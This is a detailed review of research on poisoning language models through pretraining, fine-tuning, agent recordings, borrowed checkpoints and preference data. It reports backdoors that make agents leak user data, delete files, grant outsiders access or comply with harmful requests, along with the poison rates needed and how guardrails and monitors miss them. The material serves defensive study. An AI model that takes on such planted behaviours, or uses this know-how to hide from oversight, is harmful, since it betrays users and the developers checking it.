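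Their result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. General quality is an average over ordinary text, where clean documents counteract poisoned ones. For a campaign like Poison Fountain, then, the share of poisoned data should still matter, and adding clean data weakens the attack. Adding clean data gives little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoor concerns inputs that clean text almost never contains.

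### The earlier test of survival

A backdoor is a practical threat only if it survives post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this from start to finish. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots through fine-tuning and preference training on clean data that taught helpfulness and safety.

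The team planted four behaviours in separate models, each at a poison rate of 0.1%. Three needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt (which could leak confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one, for every user who asked.

The gibberish behaviour survived best. The finished chatbots produced gibberish in up to 100% of their responses when the trigger was present, and were as fluent as clean models when it was absent. The behaviour still clearly survived at a poison rate of 0.001%. Prompt repetition also survived. Under a hand-written extraction attempt, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did, and the gap widened when the attacker could try up to ten times. The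 planted preferences survived as a consistent bias towards the chosen product or falsehood.

Compliance with harmful requests did not survive later training. By the researchers' measure, the poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones. The poison still had an effect, since the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, safety training may have contributed less to the attack's failure than it seems, and a more capable model might behave differently.

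This experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share of the training data, because models of every size trained on the same amount of text. Larger models were more vulnerable to prompt repetition, but Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size for the other behaviours. They trained on only about 5% of the data that the model design's developers had used, so they describe their work as an approximation of industrial training.

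### Backdoors in agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, reports the first pretraining backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action chosen by the attacker. Such a backdoor can do more harm than one that makes a chatbot write gibberish, because an agent can carry out commands on someone's computer.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then used clean data to turn each one into a command-line agent, which does what a user asks by writing commands for the computer to run. They first fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about command-line work and some about safety. Next came preference training on 9,369 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, followed by reinforcement learning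 on command-line tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger on about 1,000 tasks each. They gave the agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the task as a success for the attacker if any attempt included the planted action. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished agent with 4 billion parameters took the action in 92.7% of tasks with one kind of trigger and in 10.5% with the other. They argue that 32 attempts is a reasonable standard because an agent in use meets many tasks and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The rates for a single attempt are much lower:

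| Trigger and way of counting | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effective trigger, any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| More effective trigger, one attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Less effective trigger, any of 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Less effective trigger, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The less effective trigger must work fairly often on a small group of tasks and almost never on the rest. If every task had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of tasks (1 − 0.982³²), but the actual figure was 10.5%.

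Average success rose with model size for both triggers and under both ways of counting, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers trained each model three times. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate of the more effective trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. Three runs at each of three sizes are enough to show a trend within this range of sizes, but not to say how steep it is.

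Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the more effective trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, again counting a success in any of 32 attempts. The rate had averaged only 30.2% before fine-tuning, apparently because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have seriously underestimated the problem.

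Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the poisoning later either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The finished poisoned agents performed about as well as a clean agent on command-line tasks. They never took the planted action on the standard command-line test, and they took it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the attack tasks without the trigger. Clean models never took it.

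The outcome also depended heavily on the poison's design. With a different design at the same 0.1% poison rate, the largest model's success rates fell from 92.7% and 10.5% to 3.2% and 0.0%. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how much poison an attack needs.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the less effective trigger in the largest model. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent still took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of tasks. The rate for a single attempt was 0.07%. The researchers present this as evidence that the backdoor persists even at very low poisoning rates, but it barely persisted, on about 14 tasks out of 1,000 in a single training run. A run with 20 times as much poison succeeded on fewer tasks, 0.8%, which they attribute to chance.

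With 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, the finished agents never took the planted action at any model size or with any trigger the researchers tried, though they trained each model only once. So the best-known number in this field isn't enough for a more harmful behaviour, at least in models this small and after this much further training. The number of documents needed may still stay constant as models grow, but at a much higher level, and these experiments can't show whether it does. In one run, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8% with the less effective trigger, although it had trained on about a tenth as many poisoned documents as the models that averaged 4.0%, and at a lower poison rate. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains that difference.

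### A planted preference that faded

The training experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests the opposite. After estimating how many planted comments would reach a corpus, Graf and colleagues tested how such text affects a model. They planted a preference for one company or product over a competitor, with no trigger, in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and then fine-tuned it on clean chat and safety data.

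To measure the preference, they took pairs of sentences that were identical except that the names were swapped, and checked which one the model considered more likely. A model with no preference should choose the attacker's favourite about half the time. At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining raised this figure by about 19 to 21 percentage points compared with a clean model, whatever the size. Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, and it removed more in the larger models:

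| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The overall decline is clear enough, though not perfectly smooth, and the last two shifts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between them. At lower poison rates, the two largest models kept somewhat more, up to about a fifth, but still much less than the smallest model.

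The figures from before fine-tuning also offer some support for the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The model with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, and the one with 65 million shifted by 9.5 points at 0.01%, a rate ten times higher. Because the larger model trained on much more text, both trained on roughly the same amount of poison, between 260,000 and 290,000 tokens. This is only a hint, because Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test the idea and the effect levels off at higher doses.

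### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of what the attacker had planted. These findings can both be right because the teams made different comparisons. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues mainly compared finished models with one another, because their pretrained models had too little training on the format of agent tasks to provide a meaningful baseline. A larger model could lose a larger share of a backdoor and still have a stronger one after fine-tuning if it had initially learned the backdoor better.

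The experiments also differ in several other ways, any of which might matter:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 40 tokens per parameter | About 100 billion tokens for every size |
| Planted behaviour | Four kinds, three with a trigger | A preference, no trigger | A harmful action, with a trigger |
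| Clean training afterwards | Fine-tuning, preference training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |
| Effect of size after that training | Clear for one behaviour only | Larger models kept a smaller share | Larger models took the action more often |

Triggers may help explain why some poisoned behavior survives later training. Clean training data is unlikely to contain the trigger, so it doesn't directly train the model to respond differently when the trigger appears. A planted preference without a trigger affects answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning changes how the model answers them. But triggers can't be the whole explanation, since the planted preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

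The amount of training can also confound comparisons between model sizes. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest got 25. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from that difference. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio constant, but their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, so their experiment didn't isolate the effect of size either.

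Allowing 32 attempts makes the backdoor in the agents look stronger, but the rates rose with size even with one attempt.

The type of post-training can affect whether a backdoor survives. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning substantially reduced attack success in software agents that already had a backdoor, while later reinforcement learning could preserve what remained. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but it tested backdoors planted after pretraining.

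### What remains unknown about frontier models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which is not a frontier model, trained on more than 20 times as much text. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. This worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from three small models to models that are orders of magnitude larger. The planted preferences showed the opposite trend, which is another reason to treat the prediction as uncertain.

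In practice, models also get much more training after pretraining. Olmo 3's Instruct models had about 15 times as many fine-tuning examples as the command-line agents. Hu and colleagues add that nobody knows how well poison survives when the main pretraining run is followed by a stage of more selective text, as it was for Olmo 3. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A longer clean stage might therefore remove more of a backdoor's effect, but there is no basis yet for saying how much clean text would be enough.

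The planted behaviours were also simple. Hu and colleagues' agents learned one fixed action. The researchers don't know whether poison could plant a behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever program the agent is writing. In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so their poison rates measure how much remains after crawling and filtering, not how much an attacker would have to publish.

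Frontier developers could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately add harmless backdoors to their large training runs, at several poison rates, and check at the end which ones remain. This would cost little compared with the run itself, and it would show how poison behaves at a scale that outside researchers can't afford.

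## Poisoned fine-tuning data and borrowed checkpoints

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, but many fine-tune one. A shop that wants a customer-service agent might download a checkpoint, gather a few thousand examples of good service and train on them for an afternoon. An attacker can poison that training by supplying some of the examples or the checkpoint, without having to get past a crawler or a web filter.

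Fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. The agent experiments described below used between about 2,400 and 54,000 examples. An attacker who gets 100 examples into a set of 4,000 has poisoned 2.5% of it.

Each fine-tuning example also influences the model more directly. It shows the model a request and exactly how to respond, while planted web text has to influence a model that is learning to predict text in general. Developers often train on a small set several times, and less clean training follows that could weaken what the model learned. Still, the small size of the set may matter less than it seems, because Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean fine-tuning data hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attacker needed. Small sets also help the defender, because a few people can read 4,000 examples but not 9 trillion tokens.

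Contractors write some fine-tuning examples to order. Others come from public repositories where anyone can upload a dataset, from customers who send their own data to a company's fine-tuning service, or from other models. In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can access the training data, the model's parameters, an adapter that other people will download, or a fine-tuning service that accepts uploads. Most published attacks assume access to the data. They also found that entirely harmless examples can weaken a chat model's refusals, so a model becoming less safe after fine-tuning doesn't prove that anyone attacked it.

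### How few examples are enough

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early study of poisoned fine-tuning data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of task, each phrased as an instruction, so that the model learns to follow instructions it has never seen. The researchers added about 100 poisoned examples containing a chosen phrase. The trained models then misjudged the tone of texts that mentioned the phrase, or answered with nonsense, even on tasks that had no poisoned examples. A developer who checked only the tasks a stranger had contributed to could therefore miss the effects on other tasks. Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, and filtering the data gave only moderate protection while reducing accuracy.

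The worst those models could do was write bad text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which can act on what they have learned. The team, from the software company ServiceNow and several research institutions in Quebec, used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers by calling software tools, for example to change an order. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites through a browser. In both tests, an agent with the planted behaviour sent private information about the user or the task to an outside server when it read something that contained the trigger, then went on with its work.

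Boisvert and colleagues ran each customer-service experiment three times and each web experiment twice. They measured success as the share of test tasks in which the agent leaked the information, with one attempt per task. With 100 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 clean ones, the customer-service agent leaked the information in 97% of tasks. The rate fell sharply to 1% with 80 poisoned examples, and to zero with 40. The web agent, trained on about 45,000 examples, leaked information in 99% of tasks with 454 poisoned examples, and the smallest number that had any effect was 225.

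*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary that Boisvert, Puri and Drouin wrote for ServiceNow's website, seems to oversimplify the team's results. It reports that poisoning 2% of the training examples was enough for a success rate above 80%, which fits the web agent. For the customer-service agent in the full paper, poisoning 2% of the examples, or 80 examples, barely worked.

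Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. At a poison rate of about 5%, the customer-service backdoor worked in 47% of tasks in a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models were more vulnerable, although the success rate here could barely rise beyond 7 billion parameters.

Other attacks have worked less consistently across models. When Li and colleagues reran published attacks under uniform conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Earlier work on larger models had reported that one type of backdoor transfers almost perfectly from the language of the poisoned examples to other languages. In the models they tested with 1 to 4 billion parameters, this transfer failed completely. The 2023 figure of "about 100 examples" is therefore a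 reasonable warning about scale but a poor estimate for any particular model.

### Agents that learn from recorded work

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks while software records what it reads and does. They then fine-tune a smaller and cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. Whoever controls a page or tool the teacher uses can therefore influence the student's training data.

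Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker injects an instruction into a web page or a tool's output, without touching the dataset. The teacher obeys the instruction, and the recording of its mistake becomes an example of good work for the student to imitate. If the teacher visits a recipe site and follows an instruction that a stranger left there, the student learns to follow such instructions too.

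In the customer-service test, the researchers put the injection in a tool that the teacher used, and 200 of the 4,000 resulting examples contained the leak. In the web version, other models gave each recording a goal, scored whether the agent's actions made sense for it, and discarded those with low scores. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples passed this quality check, or 2.3% of about 54,000. When the students encountered the same injected text, they leaked information in 100% of customer-service tasks and about 92% of web tasks.

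After training on the recordings, the students obeyed the injection 100% and about 92% of the time, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning. The researchers measured those earlier rates because, as they point out, a sceptic could call this ordinary prompt injection. The poison made an existing weakness much worse, which is a little different from planting a new behaviour. It still counts as data poisoning because it changed the students' parameters.

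The experiment does not measure how often a teacher would encounter such a page on the real web. Boisvert and colleagues controlled the environment, so they could make sure the teacher encountered the injection often enough. An outside attacker would have to guess which sites or tools a developer's teacher will use.

### What the defences caught

The team tested several safeguards that a careful developer might already have. Guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, screened the datasets before training. Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's to find the main directions in which training changed them, then flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. Versions of GPT-5 judged the agent's actions as it worked. The table gives the result with the highest detection rate for each test.

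| Defence | Web agent: poison caught | Web agent: false alarms | Customer service: poison caught | Customer service: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four guardrail models, on directly poisoned data | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| Best of four guardrail models, on recordings from a poisoned environment | 69.3% | 0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Watch the Weights, on a backdoored checkpoint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
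| Best GPT-5 model as judge | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |

Most of these results are discouraging. A screen that flags half the clean examples would force the developer to throw away much of the dataset, and a detector that flags nearly everything gives no information. Customer service data causes so many false alarms partly because it includes addresses and payment details, which a guardrail model may treat as suspicious wherever they appear. Watch the Weights did badly because it needs a sample of normal activity for comparison, and the available sample was too unlike the agent's real tasks.

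The paper's claim that prominent safeguards "fail to detect or prevent" the behaviour is too strong for the web agent, where GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms. However, the full GPT-5 caught only 29% there, and GPT-5 mini caught nothing in customer service, so a developer couldn't have picked the right judge in advance. Sending data to a server can be a legitimate part of a task, so a judge needs the user's request and a record of the agent's earlier actions to tell a leak from normal work.

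The guardrail model was also partly effective, catching 69% of the poisoned web recordings. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 poisoned examples it missed would still have been more than enough, because 225 had some effect in the direct attack. That is plausible, but it compares two different attacks, and 225 examples were only enough for the effect to begin, not for it to be reliable.

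Ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the backdoors, because agents trained on directly poisoned data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. The ServiceNow summary even describes the backdoored agents as improved, which could tempt a developer to choose one. They did improve on the model before fine-tuning. In the environment experiment, for example, the share of customer-service tasks completed rose from 23% to 44%. But clean fine-tuning on the same kind of task should produce a similar gain, so the poison probably didn't cause the improvement.

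### When a model writes the training data

In those experiments, the bad behaviour was visible in the recordings to anyone who knew what to look for. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues, showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Another version used a teacher that earlier training had made broadly malicious. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended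 questions, compared with less than 1% for a student trained on numbers from a normal teacher.

The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model or very closely related ones. The student also had to train on the data, since showing it the same number lists in a prompt didn't work. This suggests that the lists contain slight statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, which only affect a model built the same way, rather than a message that any reader could decode.

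Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any text at all. Let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether that step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

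Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the step usually moves the student a little closer to the trait and never moves it away, whatever the text is about. If the two models had different starting points, each would have its own *J*, so the expression would no longer be a square and could be positive or negative. The proof covers only one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, but it explains why a shared starting point matters so much.

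This study examined how models learn and involved no attacker, but it matters for poisoning because its result limits what content filters can do. A developer who trains a new model on answers from an older one may not realise that transfer can occur because both come from the same base. If something is wrong with the older model, cleaning up its answers may not be enough. A record of which model wrote the data, and what that model was built from, is more useful here than filtering because it would show whether the two models share a base. Using a teacher from an unrelated family should also prevent this kind of transfer, although the student would still copy any bad behaviour visible in the examples.

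### Borrowed checkpoints

Someone who downloads a checkpoint inherits the effects of all its training data, usually without being able to see any of it. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft distinguished malware in a model file from a backdoor in the model. The malware runs when someone opens the file, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor involves no malicious program for a scanner to find.

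Fine-tuning a compromised checkpoint on clean data does little to repair it. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models further, as an unsuspecting developer would. The customer-service model still leaked information in more than 90% of tasks after up to 5,000 clean examples, and the web model in 100%. The web test favored the defender because its clean examples came from the same source as the poisoned ones.

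The starting backdoors were very strong, however. The researchers used poison rates of 25% to 50%, which someone reading the dataset would probably notice. Someone who trains and publishes a checkpoint can use rates that high because nobody else sees the data. This is a large part of why borrowed checkpoints are a distinct risk.

A coding agent often has the same permissions as the programmer who uses it. *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. Microsoft published the post as research, and its summary describes what poisoning can do but mentions no actual attacks. Three of the post's five named authors also worked on a detailed experiment that appeared the same month.

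For that experiment, reported in *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored two recent open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and ran them in isolated environments. The planted actions were deleting the user's files, leaking their commands and giving an outsider access to their computer. The researchers then put the trigger into five open-source software projects that the models had not trained on, and measured the share of trials in which the planted action took effect.

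These models were much harder to backdoor than one would expect from the earlier results. In tests of one planted action, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar projects with about 240 poisoned examples, or about 8% of the training set. With about 600, or 17%, success rates across the three actions and two models ranged from 33% to 63%. With about 1,200, or 25%, they ranged from 84% to 95%. (Syros and colleagues report higher poison rates for the same sets because they compare the poisoned examples with only part of the clean data.) A fine-tuning attack modelled on one from 2024 worked in at most 1% of trials on unfamiliar projects.

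Part of the gap between these figures and those in *Malice in Agentland* probably comes from the tests. Boisvert and colleagues tested their poisoned datasets on tasks of the same kind as those used in training, where backdoors work more easily. On tasks similar to their training data, the backdoors in the coding agents also worked in 86% to 100% of trials, even at the 17% poison rate. The models differ too, since Qwen3.5 models reason at length before acting and have had much more post-training. They would be difficult to backdoor for a poisoner who can only slip a few dozen examples into someone else's dataset, but someone who controls the whole training run and publishes the resulting model can use a high poison rate.

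Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have exposed the poisoning. Syros and colleagues then used a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks and report that this restored "most or all" of the loss. This holds for the smaller model, whose average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31% to 24% after poisoning and then rose to 36%. But the original model did not get the extra training, which might have improved a clean model too. The larger model's average on a standard programming test fell from 54% to 47% and stayed there. It recovers only if runs that timed out are excluded, and users would surely notice those.

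Reinforcement learning barely affected the backdoors. Their success rate on unfamiliar projects went from 95% to 96% in the smaller model and stayed at 84% in the larger one. Boisvert and colleagues, who tested only fine-tuning, had predicted something like this. Such reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing its task, and an agent that leaks data on the side still finishes it.

Whether a backdoor works also depends on the harness, the software that gives a coding agent's model its tools and carries out its commands. Backdoors learned with one harness still worked in 74% to 77% of trials with a second and 37% to 63% with a third. Syros and colleagues could also make a backdoor that activated only in one particular harness. A company that tests a downloaded model in a simplified setup could therefore miss a backdoor, so the researchers recommend testing the model in the harness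 where it will be used.

The backdoored models openly mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, so a person or program reading it could catch them. But other researchers have trained models whose reasoning looks harmless while they carry out an attacker's wishes, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model hasn't been compromised.

An attacker who has the checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an agent that researchers backdoored by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique in use. Earlier that year, Li and colleagues had found that older methods of editing parameters lost much of their effect on modern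 open models. Microsoft's result suggests that this protection was temporary. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits, which is one of several ways to scan a checkpoint for backdoors.

Better records would make borrowed models safer, but they can't guarantee that they are safe. A digital signature can show who published a checkpoint and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the publisher is honest or that its training data was clean. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that signatures, dataset descriptions and lists of a model's components improve transparency without establishing that the model behaves safely. Syros and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the damage a bad model could do, by running agents in isolated environments and giving them only the permissions they need.

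## Poisoned preference data and attacks spread over several stages

After fine-tuning, most developers train the model further on comparisons that record only which of two answers someone preferred. A false comparison can therefore look like an honest difference of taste.

### From a choice to a changed model

To create preference data, a model writes two answers to a request, and a person or another model marks the better one. Suppose a cook asks the recipe assistant for a leek soup and gets one recipe with potatoes and one with turnips. An honest rater picks the recipe with potatoes.

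In the older approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model reads a request and an answer and produces a score, *r*. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

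Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, the language model might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Let π be the probability that the model now gives an answer and π₀ the probability that it gave at the start. Training maximises the average of

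*r*(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The maximisation above has an exact solution, in which *r* equals β × log(π / π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given request. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the developer can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs by minimising

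−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

### Where a false label enters

A false label swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" answers. In DPO, training on the swapped pair directly makes the language model more likely to give the bad answer relative to the good one. With a reward model, the false label changes only how the reward model scores answers, and those scores affect the language model later, when it is trained on them.

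Suppose raters compare potato soup with turnip soup 100 times, and all the labels favour potato soup except five false ones. The reward model fits these labels best when it gives potato soup a 95% chance of winning, so it still scores potato soup higher. An attacker would need more than half the labels to reverse the order. A trigger removes most of the competition from honest labels, as it does in pretraining. If only the attacker's requests mention a red kettle, every label on those requests favours turnip soup. Honest labels on other requests still have some influence, because real reward models generalise from one request to another.

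Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of false labels on a simplified form of DPO. If *p* is the probability that the model currently assigns to the honest choice, an honest label pushes the parameters towards that choice with a strength of 1 − *p*, and a flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of *p*. The difference between the two is always 1, multiplied by β and by how much the answers differ. Each flip therefore shifts the training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has already learned, and the shifts simply add up. This gives a minimum for the attacker:

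number of flips ≥ *G* / (2β)

Here *G* measures how strongly the clean data would push the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants. More clean pairs of the same kind make *G* larger, so in this setting the share of false labels matters more than the count. But the attacker in this analysis can only change labels and can't add a trigger that the clean pairs lack.

### The early experiments

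Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker who works as a rater and plants a backdoor to make a chatbot comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger. They simulated the attack on about 42,500 public comparisons from Anthropic by adding the trigger to some requests and swapping the labels on those comparisons.

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. It preferred the safer answer in only 42.5% of test pairs containing the trigger, down from 73.3%. It did as well as before on pairs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. Getting the behaviour into language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters took about 5% of the pairs, or 3% if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic or the developer ran the final training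 twice over the data. Rando and Tramèr generated one answer to each of 224 test requests and compared the scores that a clean reward model gave them, so the 3% and 5% thresholds mark where answers became clearly more harmful and don't correspond to a particular attack success rate.

The second step weakens the attack because the language model writes its own answers, and a corrupted reward model can only reward a harmful answer if the language model happens to write one. At 42.5% accuracy, the reward model is also close to random, so it gives the language model little consistent direction. At a poison rate of 5%, its accuracy fell to 28%, which shows a much clearer preference for harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF's tolerance for honest disagreement between raters also weakens the attack.

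Once the backdoor got through, however, it worked on harmful topics the model hadn't seen in training. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without the later steps, didn't produce such a general backdoor.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger. The poisoned pairs they added amounted to 1% of one public dataset and just under 5% of another, and they also put the poisoned answers into the fine-tuning data. Instead of using PPO, they trained the language model in three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote 32 answers to each request, the reward model picked the best one, and they fine-tuned the language model on the picks.

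The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of test requests. Praise was easier to plant than criticism, and in 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the mentions appeared for at least 95% of requests. These figures are based on the answer the poisoned reward model ranked highest for each request, so they may overstate how often a user who received a single answer would see the mentions.

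This success without a trigger fits the soup example. Honest answers to ordinary questions rarely mention the chosen company, so the honest labels contain little that would train the reward model to give low scores to such mentions.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that the two poisoned datasets depended on each other. The language model had to produce the attacker's planted mentions occasionally, and the reward model had to score answers containing them much higher than answers without them. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few with the planted mention unless most of the answers already had one. They therefore suggest using different sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. The advice is sensible, but they tested it only by re-ranking existing answers, not by retraining a model on data from separate sources.

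### Whether DPO is easier to poison

DPO has no second step to weaken a false label, so one would expect it to be more vulnerable than PPO. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) concluded that it is, because poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough for DPO, while PPO required at least 4%. They used the same Anthropic data and a similar backdoor in three models with about 7 billion parameters.

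The 0.5% figure assumes an unusually well-placed attacker, who can train a copy of the model on the clean data and use it to find the pairs with the most influence. When the researchers poisoned pairs at random, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about the same as PPO. The figure also depends on long training. In Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned pairs | After two passes through the data | After five passes |
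|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, most influential | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |

After five passes, the influential pairs did as much damage as eight times as many random pairs, but after two passes they did hardly any damage. The most influential pairs also differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, so an attacker couldn't reliably choose them using a different model.

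Choosing pairs in a similar way had barely helped Rando and Tramèr's attack, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect the separate reward model is the reason. The comparison suggests that DPO is easier to poison for an attacker with inside knowledge, but that neither method is clearly more resistant to someone who flips labels at random. Attacks without a trigger were much harder and, even with influential pairs, required poisoning about 25% of the data, an amount the researchers call impractical.

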